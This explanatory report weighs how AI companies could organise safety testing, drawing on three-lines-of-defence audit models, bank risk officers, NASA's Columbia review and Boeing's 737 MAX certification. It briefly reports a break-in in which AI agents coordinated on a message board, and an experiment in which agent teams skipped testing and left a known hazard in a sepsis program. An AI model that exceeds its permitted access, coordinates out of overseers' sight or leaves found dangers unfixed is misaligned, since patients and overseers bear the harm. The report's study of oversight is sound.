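At a correlation of 0.5, the second team still catches 80% of all faults, but only 40% of those the first team missed. A fully independent team that missed 60% of all faults would catch just as many of those. So a separate team can be considerably worse at testing, perhaps because it has poorer access, and still be the more useful second check. In practice the advantage would be smaller, since no two teams in the same company are fully independent.

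A shared manager makes the two teams' errors more correlated, because someone who dismisses one team's odd result will probably dismiss the other's. A shared deadline does the same by making both teams stop early on the same models. A shared dataset is easier to overlook. If both teams use the same 200 questions about pathogens and none covers a particular technique, both will miss a model that has mastered it, even if the teams work in different buildings under different managers.

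Nobody knows the values of q and ρ for AI testing, since a fault that both teams miss may leave no trace until it does harm. A company could estimate them by secretly training a dangerous ability into a test model and seeing which teams find it. The calculation also assumes that a company acts as soon as either team finds the fault. Before the Hugging Face break-in, two groups of OpenAI staff noticed the agents' message board, but the testing continued.

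### Three lines of defence

Many large companies combine the two arrangements and add a third check. In the "three lines of defence" model, the people who make a product manage its risks, and specialists in risk and compliance support and challenge them. A permanent internal audit unit, which is independent of management and reports directly to the board, then examines whether both groups are doing their jobs.

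*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how AI companies could use the three-lines model. Research leads and product managers would be the first line, risk and legal staff the second, and internal auditors the third. An embedded tester would belong to the first line. OpenAI's Preparedness team looked more like a second line, although it had a narrower job than a bank's risk department. If a company closes such a team and replaces it only with embedded testers, its developers are largely checking their own work.

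But Schuett preferred that big technology companies, which already have risk departments, widen those departments' duties instead of setting up a new team. He thought that adding a department just for AI could make it less clear who was responsible. He also observed that technical safety teams rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management.

Internal auditors would tell the board how far to trust the testers' conclusions. If a head of Preparedness reported that Heron was below the High threshold, an auditor would check which version of the model the testers used, which tests they left out and who decided when to stop. In the 2023 paper, Schuett suggests that auditors could also sit in on discussions of test results, check whether the company follows its safety framework and receive reports from whistleblowers.

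Schuett found no public evidence that the leading AI developers had such a unit for these risks. Google's parent company has internal auditors, but he thought big technology companies' auditors often neglected the dangers of AI to society.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares what auditors could examine. Auditing models gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is expensive and delays releases, and the findings soon go out of date. Auditing governance, such as who can stop a release and how bad news reaches the board, costs less, and the findings stay valid for longer. A governance audit could show whether a reorganised testing team still had its staff, its budget and a way to reach the board.

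Audits would have to be frequent enough to be useful. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could miss three releases. They favour checking different subjects at different intervals. They also suggest that a company could employ its own chief auditor and hire outside specialists, which would limit how many outsiders see its most sensitive information.

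There is little evidence that the three lines model reduces risk. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it does, although 75% of respondents in a 2015 survey of internal auditors said their organisation followed it. He quotes the objection that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Critics also say that the specialists often lack the independence or skill to challenge the people making money, and that the extra layers create false confidence.

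The evidence on internal audit alone is slightly better. Schuett cites a survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. Perception is a weak measure, though, because an audit can reassure managers without making anything safer. Schuett also warns that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that much depends on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practice. At an AI company, few people would know enough about both auditing and frontier models to do that.

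### Banks

The best quantitative evidence comes from banks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored the strength of each bank's risk management for every year from 1994 to 2009. The score depended on whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also included the financial experience of the board's risk committee and how often it met.

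The economists then measured each bank's tail risk in the following year as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher had 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk, depending on the statistical method. That is a modest difference, equivalent to an average fall of about 4.1% to 4.4% on those days instead of 4.7%. During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks that had scored well beforehand also had fewer bad loans and higher profits.

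Cautious banks may both hire powerful risk officers and take fewer risks. Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for lasting differences between banks, and further tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole result. They still thought it very difficult to establish whether powerful risk officers caused banks to take fewer risks. One of their findings suggests that a bank's culture matters a lot. The banks that suffered most in the Russian crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their risk management afterwards any more than other banks did.

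Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied reporting lines in a sample of 372 US banks. Between July 2007 and December 2008, banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns and profitability than the others, and banks whose officer reported to the chief executive did worse. Most of the other measures of risk governance had no significant relationship with performance. This is the closest evidence on whom an AI company's testers should report to, but it covers only results for shareholders in one crisis.

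Later studies were less favourable. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed US banks with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with more than $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. Four economists compared banks that had to create these roles with banks that already had them, and with banks just below the size limits. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports that, across 120 versions of the analysis, risk was significantly lower in 3%, significantly higher in 14% and not significantly different in the rest.

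At the usual 5% level of significance, chance alone would produce a result close to that 3%. The 14% is weak evidence that the new roles made banks riskier, because the 120 versions use overlapping data. The study also had too few banks near the $50 billion limit to compare those just above and below it. An earlier version, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), did find that risk fell after the law passed, so other parts of the law may have reduced it.

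Another study, by the sociologist Kim Pernell and colleagues, examined the use of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets, at the 157 largest US banks between 1995 and 2010. According to the University of Toronto, banks with a chief risk officer made more use of the riskiest kinds, but not of the safer, traditional ones.

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin 2017), a paper from the same project, offers two explanations. Risk officers had come to see their job as getting the highest return for a given level of risk, which made the new derivatives attractive to them. Appointing them may also have led other managers to worry less about risk, because somebody else was now looking after it. The second explanation is the advocates' argument for shared responsibility, and it has some evidence behind it.

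These studies conflict less than they seem to. By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer, so the differences between banks came from the officer's standing and the quality of the committee. The evidence from Dodd-Frank is mostly about banks that had to create these roles without having wanted them. Simply having the roles seems to do little to prevent losses. JPMorgan Chase had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion on a trading strategy in 2012, as Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer* (2012) points out. A risk officer with standing may reduce losses if they consider that their job.

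These results from banks are hard to apply to AI companies. A bank's shareholders lose money when its risk controls fail, and researchers can measure those losses daily from its share price. Most of the harm from an AI-assisted biological attack would fall on people who own no shares in the company. An AI company with poor controls could also go for years without a disaster, so nobody could calculate its tail risk from past losses.

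### NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles many times before, and NASA had gradually come to accept these strikes.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority. Board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," as Warwick of FlightGlobal reported. The authority would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver, which is permission to fly without meeting a requirement. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

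But NASA already had a separate safety office, created after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. The office had little direct authority over the shuttle programme, and safety staff depended on the programme for much of their funding. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised staff in the programme's own safety processes for not speaking up about foam, which meant they could not provide the checks and balances that were their purpose. An AI company could make the same mistake by giving its testers a separate department but leaving the head of research in control of their computing power.

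The board investigated one accident in great depth but had no similar agency with a different structure to compare with NASA. NASA had also cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, so organisation was not the only problem. A well-designed safety office might also have failed with so few people.

An AI company would find the authority over waivers hard to copy. NASA's engineers had detailed requirements for a machine whose physics they largely understood, so they could tell when a flight would breach one. AI companies have no agreed tests of that kind, and they write, and can rewrite, their own thresholds. The closest thing to a waiver was probably OpenAI's decision to continue some work on Astra when its framework, at least on a strict reading, called for a halt. Under NASA's proposed system, someone with no stake in Astra's schedule would have had to approve that exception.

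### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft but had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Boeing had selected and managed these employees itself since 2009.

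The authorised employees had the advantages that supporters of embedding describe. They worked beside the designers, understood the aircraft and could see information that the FAA did not have. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and considered the result catastrophic. The final report of the House Transportation Committee, published in September 2020, found that Boeing had not shared this with the FAA, although some of the authorised employees knew about it.

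The committee also cited an internal survey from 2016. Of the authorised employees who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In October 2019 an international panel of aviation regulators had also found signs of undue pressure on these employees, and concluded that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly. People with access already had the result of the simulator test. They needed a safe way to report it to someone outside the project, which better access would not have given them.

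Embedded checks can work. Flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees, and the agency did not have enough engineers to do all the work itself. When Congress reformed certification in December 2020, it kept delegation, so the employees could stay close to the designers, but it gave the FAA more control over who does the work and prohibited Boeing's supervisors from interfering.

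Testers embedded in AI companies have less support than Boeing's employees had. The FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft, and it grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash. A frontier model doesn't need a regulator's licence before release, so an embedded tester doesn't act for anyone outside the company. But a Boeing employee's approval of a system could count as the FAA's approval, whereas a tester's report at OpenAI still goes to an advisory group.

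Aviation also learns from its accidents much more thoroughly than the AI industry does. Investigators recovered the flight recorders from both crashes and could trace second by second what MCAS had done. AI companies have had few serious incidents, and the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in did not examine why staff had missed the warnings.

### Teams of AI agents

A recent experiment bears on whether a team needs a single owner for safety, although its subjects were AI models. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to choose between catching nearly every case and staying within a limit on costs. Either one agent did the whole job or a manager agent divided it among eight others.

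With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix a danger they had found, because each kept to its own part. Making the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements.

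The finding may carry over to people in one respect. Psychologists know that people are less likely to act when others could, so a reorganisation that divides responsibility for catastrophic risk could make staff less likely to act on it. Because the safety lead worked inside the team and could fix problems directly, the result supports naming an owner more than creating a separate department.

This evidence supports only limited conclusions. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and on another task, recommending news articles, the gap for Mythos Preview was just three points. Every agent in a team was a copy of the same model, so reviewers may have had the same blind spots as the agents they reviewed. The agents also had no careers to protect. An agent that learns it is in charge of safety can rewrite the program itself, but a human safety lead may never hear about the problem,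 or may have to persuade a chief executive to delay a launch.
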